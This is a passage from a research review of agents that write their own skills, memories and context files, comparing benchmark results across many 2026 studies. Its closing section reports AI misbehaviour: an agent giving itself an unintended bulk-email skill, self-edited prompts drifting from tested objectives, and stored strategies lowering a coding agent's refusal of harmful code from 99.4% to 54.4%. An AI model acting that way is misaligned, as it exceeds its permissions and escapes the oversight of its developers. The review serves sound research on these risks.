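In an online discussion of *ContinualSkillBench*, one of the researchers said that stronger models benefit more reliably from maintaining skills than weaker ones do. The scores give this claim little support. GPT-4o, by far the weakest of the three models, improved in four of the five fields, the same number as Opus 4.7, and had a slightly larger average gain. Only GPT-5.3-Codex improved in all five. The stronger models did recover a larger share of their missing points (19% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 14% for Opus 4.7, against 9% for GPT-4o), but this measures the size of the gain rather than how reliably it appears.

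The skills themselves offer more support for the claim. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote fewer skills than GPT-4o (205 compared with 384) but used them more often. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as a judge, also gave them a higher average score, 7.9 compared with 5.7. GPT-4o tended to write a separate skill for each narrow problem instead of combining related lessons. However, better-written skills do not necessarily lead to larger gains, and the sequential agents could also draw on their earlier work and feedback.

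Guan and colleagues tested this with the two stronger models in law, finance and healthcare. In a third condition, the agent kept its earlier work and feedback in context but could not create or change skills.

| Model and field | Independent | Earlier work and feedback only | With an editable skill store |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, law | 58.5 | 61.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, finance | 43.5 | 48.2 | 49.5 |
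| GPT-5.3-Codex, healthcare | 37.9 | 65.5 | 61.4 |
| Opus 4.7, law | 55.6 | 60.8 | 59.5 |
| Opus 4.7, finance | 41.4 | 39.8 | 44.2 |
| Opus 4.7, healthcare | 42.2 | 65.8 | 63.1 |
| Average | 46.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 |

Earlier work and feedback raised the average by 10.4 points, and the skill store added nothing more. Maintaining skills therefore did not help these strong models on average, so the result does not show that they benefit more reliably than a weaker model. GPT-4o was not tested in this experiment, so its gain from the skill store alone is unknown.

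The averages were equal, but the results differed by type of task. On questions with one exact answer, skills gave higher scores in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth. On open-ended questions, they gave lower scores in five of six. A written procedure can help an agent meet a strict format, but it may also lead the agent to repeat an old solution when a new one would be better.

Keeping all earlier work in context becomes impractical as an agent's history grows, so the researchers also tried retrieving only parts of past trajectories. In healthcare, Opus 4.7 scored 57.4 with retrieval, compared with 42.2 for independent tasks, 63.1 with the skill store and 65.8 with the full context. A library may therefore be useful mainly as a compact substitute for a long record.

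### What experience adds beyond a skill file

The experiments with Voyager, Agent Skill Induction and SkillWeaver compare agents with and without a skill library. They show that a library can help, but not how much of the benefit comes from experience, because the model might have written useful skills without it. *EvoClawBench* compares skills written with and without experience from a run, and finds no consistent advantage for those based on a run. *ContinualSkillBench* finds a substantial benefit from experience, but the agent gets almost all of it from earlier work and feedback, without writing any skills.

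These results are compatible if experience matters most when it contains information the model could not have worked out in advance. A model cannot know where the search box is on an unfamiliar website, or which answer format an evaluator requires, until it has tried. By contrast, the instructions and files for an *EvoClawBench* task may already contain most of what the agent needs to write a procedure. None of the studies tested this explanation directly.

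Robotics fits the same pattern, since a model can learn how a particular robot grips an object only by trial. In *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), agents developed programs for eight new tasks. Their average success rate was 40.0% with a library from earlier tasks and 21.3% without one, and the rate was higher with the library on five of the eight tasks. In *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026), success on 20 long tasks rose from 52.9% to 82.2% as the library grew from zero to 136 skills learned on other tasks. Neither comparison included skills written without experience or an agent that kept only its raw records.

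*SkillEvolBench* (2026) compares agents with no skills, with records of past attempts, with skills written from a task's description alone, and with skills written after attempts. It counts experience as a reusable skill only if the finished library also helps with new tasks that require the agent to choose, adapt and combine what it has learned. The agents adapted to the tasks they had practised but did not reliably form skills they could use on new ones.

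## Are the instructions agents write as good as those people write?

In most direct comparisons so far, agents have done better with instructions that people wrote or checked than with their own. In two small exceptions, GPT-4's rules in ExpeL beat the researchers' hand-written ones, and Agent Workflow Memory roughly matched human-written web workflows. In both cases, the model based its instructions on past attempts. In most of the larger 2026 tests, the model wrote its instructions before trying the task, which may explain part of the difference.

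### How SkillsBench compares skills

The largest of these tests comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*. The June 2026 version has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Nearly all would take a human specialist more than an hour. An agent attempts the same task under different conditions:

- With no skills, it receives only the task.
- With curated skills, it also has a folder of skills that people chose for that kind of work. The task never names them, so the agent has to find and open them itself.
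- With self-written skills, a model writes the skills first and an agent then works with those alone.

A fixed set of automated tests checks every result. Because the model, scaffold and task stay the same, the difference between two pass rates measures the effect of the skills.

Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points that eliminated about a quarter of the failures. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 points (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and 25.7 points (GLM 5.1).

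The gains were largest where a skill supplied specialist knowledge. On a task to find flood-risk stations in streamflow data, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5% with a skill that named the statistical distribution the US Geological Survey uses for floods. Skills raised the pass rate by an average of 11.6 points in software engineering, which models already know well, compared with 28.8 in natural science. Curated skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes because they prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked.

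The 16.6 points are probably more than a typical user would gain, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the researchers chose skills from the top quarter of their own quality scale. A model may also have drafted some of the "curated" skills. Contributors took them from public repositories or their own experience, and the researchers describe screening the task instructions for AI-written text, but not the skills. The benchmark therefore measures the value of skills that people have selected and checked, but not necessarily written.

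### Skills written before the first attempt

Li and colleagues tested self-written skills with three of the 18 combinations. In a first session, the agent received the task and skill-creator, Anthropic's guide to writing skills. It could inspect the task's files but was told in its prompt not to solve the task. In a second session, a fresh agent attempted the task with the new skills.

| Scaffold and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills | Effect of self-written skills |
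|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% | −11.5 points |

All three did worse with their own skills than with none. Between three and eight of the 261 planned runs were missing for each combination. Even if all the missing runs were counted as failures, they would explain at most about three percentage points of any drop.

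The February version of the benchmark, *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found that self-written skills had almost no effect on average. Across five combinations tested on 84 tasks, the average change was −1.3 points. Opus 4.6 gained 1.4 points and GPT-5.2 lost 5.6. Curated skills raised the average by 16.2 points across seven combinations, a gain similar to June's.

The procedure changed between the two versions. In February, the agent wrote its guidance and then solved the task in the same run, so it still had everything it had read and worked out while writing. In June, the second agent had the skills without the reasoning behind them, which is closer to how an agent uses a stored skill weeks later. The models, the tasks and the writing instructions also changed, so the larger drop is not evidence that newer models write worse skills.

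In both versions, the model writes the skill before it has made an attempt, seen an error or received a score, so neither version measures learning from experience. The model can record only what it already knows or can learn from the task's files, whereas a curated skill can contain what people learned from years of similar work. *EvoClawBench* tested skills written after a run and found no consistent advantage for them.

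### Why the self-written skills did worse

To explain the drop in June, Li and colleagues read a few trajectories, mostly from tasks with extreme differences between conditions. They identified three causes.

**Skills never found.** In 10 of 12 trajectories from Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never listed, opened or mentioned the new skills.

Writing a skill can take effort away from the task itself. In the Claude Code runs, both sessions shared a workspace within a single trial. On one task, exporting a 3D model, the first agent produced a correct export but left it in a temporary folder because its job was to write a skill. The trial ended while it was still writing. Without skills, the agent passed this task.

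Another task required the mass of a scanned object. The self-written skill stated that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The agent ran the script without questioning it in both trials, and its answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill warned against this assumption. The example is less clear-cut, however, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to also accept the millimetre reading.

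Even the clearest success of a self-written skill was in effect an answer key for one task, not a reusable lesson. The task was to fix a web page whose elements shifted as it loaded. The agent passed every time with its own skill and never with the curated one. Its own skill listed the exact components at fault and every page element that the tests would check.

These causes don't fully account for the results. A skill that an agent never opens should barely change the pass rate, yet the drops were largest for Codex and Gemini CLI, where most of the agents examined never opened their skills. The shared workspace can't explain those drops either, since only the Claude Code runs had one. Agents in other trajectories may have opened bad skills, or some other difference in the setup may have lowered the scores, but a dozen hand-picked trajectories aren't enough to tell.

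### Diagnosing and revising a skill

A poor first draft may matter less if the model can find its flaws. *SKILLAXE* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) presents a method that runs the agent with and without a skill and compares the results. The method checks whether the skill helped, whether its description leads the agent to load it for the right tasks, whether the agent followed it, and whether it covers the main ways of doing the task. A model then rewrites the skill based on the findings. No step requires reference answers or the benchmark's tests.

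The method is meant to distinguish bad instructions from bad execution. Suppose a skill requires a yellow background with the colour code FFFF00, and the agent uses a different yellow. The rule stays, because the agent made the mistake. If the skill had specified only "yellow", the revision would add the code.

The researchers tested one round of revision on 77 SkillsBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, with two attempts per task.

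| Skills | Tasks with usable output | Pass rate, benchmark's tests | Pass rate, model as judge | Mean score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 26.7% | 42.7% | 24.9% |
| Self-written, unrevised | 49.4% | 32.5% | 39.0% | 25.8% |
| Self-written, revised | 72.7% | 41.6% | 54.5% | 27.3% |
| Human-written | 68.8% | 51.9% | 62.3% | 46.0% |

Revision closed 47% of the gap between unrevised and human-written skills on the benchmark's own tests, and 67% when a model judged the output. In the last column, revised skills closed only 11% of the gap between no skills and human-written ones, and their 2.4-point gain over no skills is well within the margin of error of eight to ten points.

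A mean score that includes partial credit should be at least as high as a strict pass rate. Since it is lower here, the pass rates must count some incomplete results, or tasks passed on only one of two attempts, as passes. The mean score is therefore the more cautious measure, and it still puts the skills people wrote far ahead.

Revised skills mainly helped the agent finish with usable output. Among the tasks where it did, it passed 57.1% both with revised skills and with no skills, compared with 75.5% with human-written skills. The revision also drew on attempts at the same tasks used in the test, so these results provide little evidence about performance on new tasks.

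Gautam and colleagues ran a separate test on new tasks from SpreadsheetBench, a set of real spreadsheet problems. A model built a skill library from 200 practice tasks, and an agent based on Microsoft's Excel Copilot then tried 50 others. It passed eight (16%) without skills and 26 (52%) with the revised library.

The revised and unrevised skill libraries both reached 52%. Revision cut the number of skills from 69 to 22 and made the agent load them more often, but the agent didn't solve any more tasks. Gautam and colleagues describe the main benefit as compression. The experiment had no human-written library, so we can't tell how close the model's library came to one.

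The size of the gain is also hard to explain. The researchers report that the agent activated skills 20.0% of the time with the unrevised library and 35.8% with the revised one. If these are shares of tasks, activating skills in only 20.0% of them could not by itself have produced a 36-point gain. The list of skill names and descriptions in the prompt may have helped on its own, or the agents may have differed in some other way.

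### Skills written from outside sources

A model can also look up information it lacks. In *OPENSKILL*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) let the model search documentation, code repositories and other web sources before writing its skills. The model also wrote its own tests, based on facts it could verify, such as the number of rows in a public dataset, and revised the skills for up to three rounds. The researchers blocked searches containing the benchmark's name or other terms that might lead to its answers.

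| Skills, on SkillsBench | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| Self-written in one pass | 23.9% | 32.2% |
| Self-written with skill-creator | 34.7% | 29.2% |
| Self-written with web search and tests | 43.6% | 42.1% |
| Human-written | 44.5% | 44.8% |

The self-written skills came within three points of the human-written ones when the model had web search and tests. This is the strongest evidence that a model can write skills about as well as people, but much of the knowledge came from people. SkillsBench's contributors took some of their skills from public repositories, so a web search could lead to the same expertise.

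The model's own tests matched the real outcome on only 60.7% of 84 tasks, when chance alone would give about 50%. On two other benchmarks, covering social reasoning and simulated science experiments, the full method beat an agent with no skills by only 1.1 to 7.3 points. Neither benchmark had human-written skills for comparison.

The other rows show that results for unaided writing are unstable. GPT-5.2 gained 7.2 points from skills written in one pass, but in February the same model and scaffold had lost 5.6 points on an earlier version of the benchmark. Skills written with skill-creator helped both models here, but all three models in the June test did worse with them. The models and procedural details differ, and either difference could explain why skills helped in one test and hurt in another.

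Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, gave models the source material directly. Their benchmark, SkillGenBench, has 187 tasks based on code repositories or long documents such as technical manuals. Six models each wrote skills using five methods, and the same model, MiniMax-2.5, used them all. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts passed.

Without skills, the success rate was 13.8% on repository tasks and 23.4% on document tasks. The best of the five methods averaged 14.4% and 25.0%, and the other four fell below the baseline on both. Of the 30 combinations of model and method, 13 beat the baseline on repository tasks and 10 on document tasks. These results agree with SkillsBench's finding that a model's first attempt at a skill often adds nothing.

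The researchers did not compare the agents' skills with human-written ones, but the way they built the benchmark offers a clue. They kept a task only if an agent could pass it with a reference skill, which they had generated and then refined using results from the task's test cases. Each task therefore had a useful skill that test results had helped to produce. The methods in the main experiment had to generate skills without using those results.

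### Context files for coding agents

The most common instructions of this kind are probably context files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent reads whenever it works on a project. They typically describe how the code is organised, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public repositories have one, and many coding agents can write one on request.

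*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether context files help agents, using four combinations of scaffold and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The agents worked on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose repositories have no context files, and 138 tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had added context files.

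| Tasks | Who wrote the file | Change in success rate | p-value | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Model | −0.5 points | 0.87 | +20% |
| Less popular repositories | Model | −2 points | 0.37 | +23% |
| Less popular repositories | Developers | +2.4 points | 0.21 | +19% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the files had no effect. None of the three changes in success is distinguishable from chance, but the rise in cost from model-written files clearly is. In a direct comparison, the developers' files beat the model-written ones (p = 0.038). The averages imply a lead of about 4.4 points, although the paper's introduction gives 7%. The researchers believe people wrote or edited the developers' files, since the text differs markedly from what models produce, but they can't be certain.

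The paper reports that developers' files raised costs by at most 19%, but according to its own cost figures, 19% is the average increase. With GPT-5.2, the cost rose from $0.38 to $0.54 per task, or 42%.

Unlike many of the agents in the SkillsBench audit, these agents followed their instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost without producing many more correct solutions. Nearly all files written by three of the four models included an overview of the repository, but agents with a context file didn't find the relevant code any sooner. Stronger models didn't reliably write better files. When the two weaker models used files written by stronger ones, their success rate rose by 2% on SWE-bench Lite and fell by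 3% on the other tasks.

Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out model-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that aren't documented elsewhere. Their experiment used only Python projects and measured only whether the code passed its tests. A file that makes an agent follow a team's style or security rules could be useful without raising the pass rate. The models wrote the files by inspecting each repository, with no record of earlier attempts, so the experiment is another test of instructions written in advance.

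*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), a smaller study with newer models, found no clear effect from developers' own files. It tested them on up to 17 tasks from three repositories, with three attempts per task. With the file in the prompt, success rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell from 58.8% to 56.9% for GPT-5.5. Khatri estimates that the study would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, so it was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

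Khatri's study did suggest that a short instruction can save time. One repository's context file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its average working time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. The comparison covered only five tasks, and Khatri had not planned it in advance, but Lulla and colleagues also found in an earlier study of Codex agents that context files shortened running times.

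## Do the gains hold up with stronger models, repeated runs and other task orders?

Most of the gains described so far come from a single run through one sequence of tasks, often with models that are now outdated. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Salesforce researchers re-tested two of the best-known methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, under harder conditions. They used the web benchmarks WebArena, VisualWebArena (910 tasks that also require the agent to interpret images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in a customer-management system).

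GPT-5-mini performed the tasks and wrote the memory, and the researchers ran every setting three times. They also told the memory writer whether each attempt had actually succeeded, which is better feedback than the model's judgement used in the original tests. The table shows average success rates.

| Memory | Task order | WebArena | VisualWebArena | SCUBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Default | 54.8% | 54.9% | 29.7% |
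| Agent Workflow Memory | Default | 54.1% | 54.5% | 28.0% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | First shuffle | 49.1% | 52.4% | not tested |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Second shuffle | 49.8% | 52.9% | not tested |
| ReasoningBank | Default | 56.3% | 55.6% | 31.1% |
| ReasoningBank | First shuffle | 49.8% | 56.0% | not tested |
| ReasoningBank | Second shuffle | 50.7% | 56.4% | not tested |
| Synapse (past trajectories) | Default | not tested | not tested | 33.2% |

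### Repeated runs

In the default order, neither method made much difference. ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points on WebArena was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). After three more runs, the averages were 54.2% without memory and 55.6% with it (p = 0.07), so a small benefit is possible but unproven.

The effect varied by website, with larger changes than the average suggests. Over six runs, ReasoningBank raised the success rate on shopping tasks from 45.8% to 51.1%, but the rate fell from 34.0% to 28.1% on tasks that span several sites.

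The largest gain in the default order came from Synapse, which writes no lessons. It solved about nine more SCUBA tasks than the agent without memory and did better in all three groups of tasks. The researchers tested it only on this benchmark and reported no significance test, but the result is another sign that raw records can match or beat written guidance.

Agents' results vary between runs even without memory. GPT-5-mini solved 65.4% of WebArena tasks at least once in three runs, but only 43.3% in all three. Memory can increase this variation, because the outcome of an early attempt changes what the agent writes, which then affects later attempts. On the 180 tasks from WebArena's site for software projects, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

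The two methods give 24 comparisons across the 12 groups of tasks in the three benchmarks. The standard deviation between runs rose in 17 comparisons, and by more than half in 11. A standard deviation from only three runs is a rough estimate, and the pattern was weaker with other models. When the researchers compared ReasoningBank with no memory on WebArena in two task orders, the spread grew in eight of 12 cases with GPT-5-mini, seven with GPT-OSS-120B and five with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The evidence that single runs are unreliable is therefore stronger than the evidence that memory always makes them less reliable.

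### Task order

The default order tends to put easier tasks first. In two of the three sequences the researchers plotted, the agent without memory solved around 75% of the earliest tasks but fewer than 40% of those numbered above 150. An agent that learns in this order can succeed at many tasks before it reaches the hard ones. Real users don't sort their requests this way, so the researchers also shuffled the tasks.

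On WebArena, both methods then scored 4.1 to 5.7 points below the agent without memory. Scores fell most on the software-project tasks, where ReasoningBank solved 45.7% in the first shuffle, compared with 53.9% without memory. Scores on forum tasks held up. On VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory lost about two points, while ReasoningBank did slightly better than in the default order.

One weakness of the comparison is that its only baseline without memory used the default task order. Order shouldn't matter to an agent without memory unless earlier tasks change the websites, but some WebArena tasks do this, for example by creating a project. If changes carried over from one task to the next, they could account for part of the drop. Running the agent without memory in a shuffled order would show whether they do.

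### Other models and a memory with more freedom

The researchers repeated part of the WebArena test with two more models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, scored 40.6% without memory, 40.5% with ReasoningBank in the default task order and 37.0% with ReasoningBank in the first shuffled order. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.0%, 51.0% and 48.0% in the same three conditions.

The Gemini result is especially useful because Ouyang and colleagues had tested ReasoningBank with the same model. In their test, memory raised the score on WebArena, excluding map tasks, from 46.7% to 53.9%. Excluding those tasks from the re-test gives roughly 51% without memory and 53% with it. The scores with memory are almost the same in both tests, so the gain is smaller in the re-test mostly because the baseline is higher. A better scaffold may already provide much of the benefit the agent got from ReasoningBank.

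Another experiment used a different kind of memory and EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office tasks in areas such as calendars, email and human resources. After each task, a second agent read the trajectory and could edit a folder of files, including the system prompt and the skills. This gave it more freedom than either of the other methods allowed. The success rate still fell slightly, from 24.5% to 22.3% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4 mini.

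### The shrinking gain from workflows

Agent Workflow Memory has been tested on WebArena often enough to compare its gains over time. In the most recent tests, reported in *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method. They averaged the results of eight attempts at each task and repeated the whole test three times.

| Test | Acting model | No memory | Workflows | Change in points |
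|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2024 | GPT-4 or GPT-4o | 23.5% | 35.5% | +12.0 |
| Agent Skill Induction, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.7% | 36.3% | +3.6 |
| ReasoningBank, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | +3.6 |
| ReasoningBank, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | −0.9 |
| ReasoningBank, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | +0.9 |
| Salesforce re-test, 2026 | GPT-5-mini | 54.8% | 54.1% | −0.7 |
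| *Hippo*, 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8% | 33.3% | −0.5 |
| *Hippo*, 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B | 35.8% | 35.4% | −0.4 |
| *Hippo*, 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 39.0% | 37.1% | −1.9 |
| *Hippo*, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.2% | 64.0% | −0.2 |

The gain from workflows fell from 12.0 points with GPT-4 to 3.6 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and −0.7 with GPT-5-mini, which suggests that workflows help weak agents and become redundant as models improve. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* similarly concludes that the older methods suit less capable web agents. But the tests used different scaffolds, and some left out map tasks or tasks that span several sites, so the decline can't be attributed to the models alone.

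A high baseline can't be the only reason the benefit disappeared in the newest results, because Claude Haiku 4.5 gained nothing despite starting from almost the same success rate as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Poor feedback is also an unlikely reason, since both 2026 tests gave the memory writer the true outcomes. Some of the smaller earlier gains may have been luck in a single run.

Song and colleagues averaged eight attempts per task, which removes much of the noise from individual attempts but not the differences between one run's memory and another's. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the spread between runs was larger on all five websites with either Agent Workflow Memory or ReasoningBank than without memory.

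### Lessons for a different environment

To find out why memory could do harm, the Salesforce researchers read a sample of the lessons ReasoningBank had stored. Many were sensible in general but useless in the agent's environment. The agent often advised itself to use a website's API, an interface for programs, although it could only operate a browser. Other lessons were to ask the user for confirmation, but no user was there to answer, so an agent that followed this advice could wait until its time ran out.

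This problem arose partly because the prompt for writing lessons didn't describe what the agent could do, and partly because some tasks were vague. In one shopping task, the user mentioned jaw bruxism (teeth grinding) and asked to see something that could help. The agent was supposed to find a mouth guard in the shop, but it gave medical advice instead and failed the task. It then wrote a lesson about gathering a patient's details before offering medical guidance, which doesn't help it find products.

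Even true outcomes can mislead an agent when the benchmark's check is faulty. One task asked how much a customer had spent at a shop on a certain day. The agent correctly answered "$0.00", but the check required "0" as a separate item and marked the answer wrong. The agent concluded from this that it should look for purchases made under other accounts.

The researchers tried three remedies. While the agent wrote its lessons, they showed it the benchmark's scoring rules, told it which actions, such as clicks, had failed, and warned it against strategies that the browser didn't support. Together these raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second, but left it about the same in the default order.

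The researchers report that this recovered 31% of the loss, but they don't state the baseline for that loss. Calculated from the rounded scores, the recovery is about 33% if the baseline is ReasoningBank's score in the default order, and 44% if it is the score of the agent without memory. In both shuffled orders, the improved version still did worse than the agent without memory. One of the remedies would also be hard to use because real requests don't come with scoring rules.

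### Hippo and the comparison of several attempts

Song and colleagues report much better results from a memory that is more selective about what it stores. For each task, Hippo follows these steps:

1. The agent makes eight separate attempts with the same memory.
2. A model judges each attempt and looks for successes that came about for the wrong reasons as well as for failures. It writes a reflection on every attempt of either kind.
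3. The model compares all eight attempts and writes one lesson, including the conditions under which it applies. It skips this step if every attempt was a sound success.
4. The model compares the new lesson with similar ones in memory. It discards duplicates, and when a new lesson replaces an old one, it deletes the old one. All other entries keep their wording.

On a later task, the scaffold finds the five most similar lessons, and the model picks one or none of them.

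| Acting model | WebArena, no memory | WebArena, Hippo | SWE-bench Verified, no memory | SWE-bench Verified, Hippo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.2% | 72.9% | 81.5% | 88.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8% | 42.5% | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 39.0% | 46.4% | 74.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35.8% | 43.6% | 68.8% | 76.5% |

Hippo gained between 7.0 and 8.7 points in every case, and the strongest model gained about as much as the weakest. ReasoningBank gained at most 1.5 points in the same tests. These results are the best evidence so far that written lessons can still help a strong model.

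However, all the main tests used the default task order, the order that favoured memory in the Salesforce study. On WebArena, the judge saw the reference answers. The model that wrote the lessons did not, but the judge's comments could reveal part of an answer. For example, after eight failures on a question about food spending, Hippo learned to add a share of the shipping cost. On a similar question about home decoration, all eight attempts with memory then gave the expected $265.69, while all eight without it gave $260.69. The agent had learned how the benchmark counts spending, but a different user might count it another way.

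WebArena also contains many near-repeats. In nearly half of 752 recorded tasks, Hippo's memory already held a lesson from a task with the same template. The SWE-bench results are more convincing in one respect, because the judge there saw neither reference solutions nor test outcomes.

Hippo raised the average cost per WebArena task from $1.93 to $2.17, but both figures cover eight attempts, and an agent that tries each task once would spend far less. Song and colleagues argue that any learning method should have to beat plain retries, which is a demanding standard by their own figures. On four of the websites, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory succeeded on 64.3% of single attempts and solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. Hippo averaged 71.8% on single attempts at the same sites. A good lesson can help on the first attempt, but retrying requires a reliable way to recognise which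 attempt succeeded.

### What happens as the memory grows

Song and colleagues also ran a sequence of 450 programming tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. At intervals, they tested each memory on the first 50 tasks and on 50 tasks from outside the sequence. Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank helped at first but eventually did worse than no memory on both sets.

After 400 tasks, Hippo succeeded on 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the new ones. The highest scores among rival methods were 62% and 60%. Hippo had kept 83 lessons, compared with 270 for Agent Workflow Memory and 665 for ReasoningBank. A version of Hippo that never deleted anything scored 72% and 66%. Each test had only 50 tasks, and all the methods learned in one order, so the exact differences are uncertain.

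Shorter experiments on WebArena suggest which parts of the design matter. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate with different ways of writing and maintaining lessons.

| How the agent writes lessons | How it updates the memory | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | | 64.2% |
| From each attempt separately | Only adds | 61.3% |
| By comparing attempts | Only adds | 70.1% |
| By comparing attempts | Can rewrite any related entry | 54.6% |
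| By comparing attempts | Adds and deletes (Hippo) | 72.9% |

Comparing attempts improved results the most, and letting agents rewrite old entries harmed them the most. The second finding fits the context collapse that Zhang and colleagues observed.

Having the judge flag lucky successes also helped. Of the 7,937 attempts that WebArena's check accepted, the judge flagged 412 as lucky, and in 345 of those the agent had given no answer. When the researchers gave Hippo only pass-or-fail labels, its success rate fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the website. This also removed the judge's comments on failures, so the drop isn't due only to losing the flags.

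### Testing a lesson before storing it

Hippo evaluates past attempts but doesn't test a new lesson before using it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds such a test. In a preliminary experiment, lessons often helped on similar tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons with no clear conditions were the most harmful, much like the API advice in the Salesforce study.

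In this method, the agent must write each lesson as a claim that software can check. The lesson states when it applies, what the agent should do, what should happen as a result, and how to verify it. One lesson covers round-trip flight bookings that give the places and dates. The agent should select "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching, and the booking database shows whether this worked.

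The scaffold then runs the agent with and without the lesson on three sets of test tasks. It stores the lesson only if the results meet all three conditions.

| Test tasks | Default number | Condition for storing the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the lesson should help | 8 | The average score rises by at least 3 points |
| Tasks chosen to expose an overly broad lesson | 16 | The lesson fails on at most 5% |
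| Tasks the agent could already solve | 16 | The average loss is at most 1 point |

If a lesson helps but fails in a recognisable type of case, the agent may narrow the lesson's conditions once and try again. The scaffold also stops using a stored lesson that later causes too many failures.

In one run, the method stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons, which raised scores by an average of 10.8 points on the tasks where they should help. A test of usefulness alone would have accepted another 101 lessons, which the method rejected because they failed on 22.8% of the tasks meant to expose overly broad lessons and lowered scores on solved tasks by 4.9 points.

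With DeepSeek-V3.1, the agent completed 88.2% of AppWorld's normal tasks and 69.4% of the harder ones, compared with 76.2% and 57.3% for ACE with a frozen playbook. It completed 39.8% of WebArena tasks. The testing itself had a smaller effect. Removing the tasks meant to expose broad lessons lowered WebArena success by 2.4 points and raised the share of harmful lessons in memory from 3.6% to 10.6%. Replacing the tests with a language model's opinion of each lesson lowered success by 3.1 points.

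The WebArena scores warrant some caution because they barely depend on the model. GPT-4o mini reached 38.6% and GPT-4o 39.2%. In SkillWeaver's tests without skills, the same models scored 9.2% and 22.6%. The scaffolds differ, but a method that almost closes such a gap needs independent confirmation. All three models are also much weaker than those of 2026, so the experiment can't show whether strong models benefit.

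The tests are small for the assurance they are meant to provide. One failure in 16 tasks is a failure rate of 6.25%, which is too high to pass, so a lesson passes only if it has no failures. Even then, its true failure rate could be as high as 17% at 95% confidence, if the tasks are independent draws. Lowering that upper bound to 5% would take 59 tasks without a failure. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter version of the rule that allows for this uncertainty, but their experiments used the simple averages. The stored lessons had an average failure rate of 1.3%. That rate should be zero if every lesson faced exactly 16 tasks, so the number of tasks must have varied or the researchers calculated the rate differently.

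Testing also takes many attempts. Running forty tasks with and without the lesson means 80 attempts for each proposal, or about 30,000 for all 380, unless the scaffold can reuse earlier results. Every test task needs an automatic check, which is available for a booking database but not for much office work.

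## What would a ban on editing one's own prompts forbid?

Developers usually test an agent before they release it. If the agent then writes its own rules or skills and follows them, users no longer get quite the agent that passed the tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent that modifies its own system prompt may drift from its original objective. It also describes a customer service agent that writes itself a skill for sending bulk email, which its designers never intended it to have. A ban on self-editing is meant to keep the agent close to the version its developers tested.

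### Evidence that stored guidance weakens safe behaviour

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding agent that used Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through software issues from SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and recorded strategies in its memory. When asked for harmful code, it refused 99.4% of requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded. Adding a sentence that told the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

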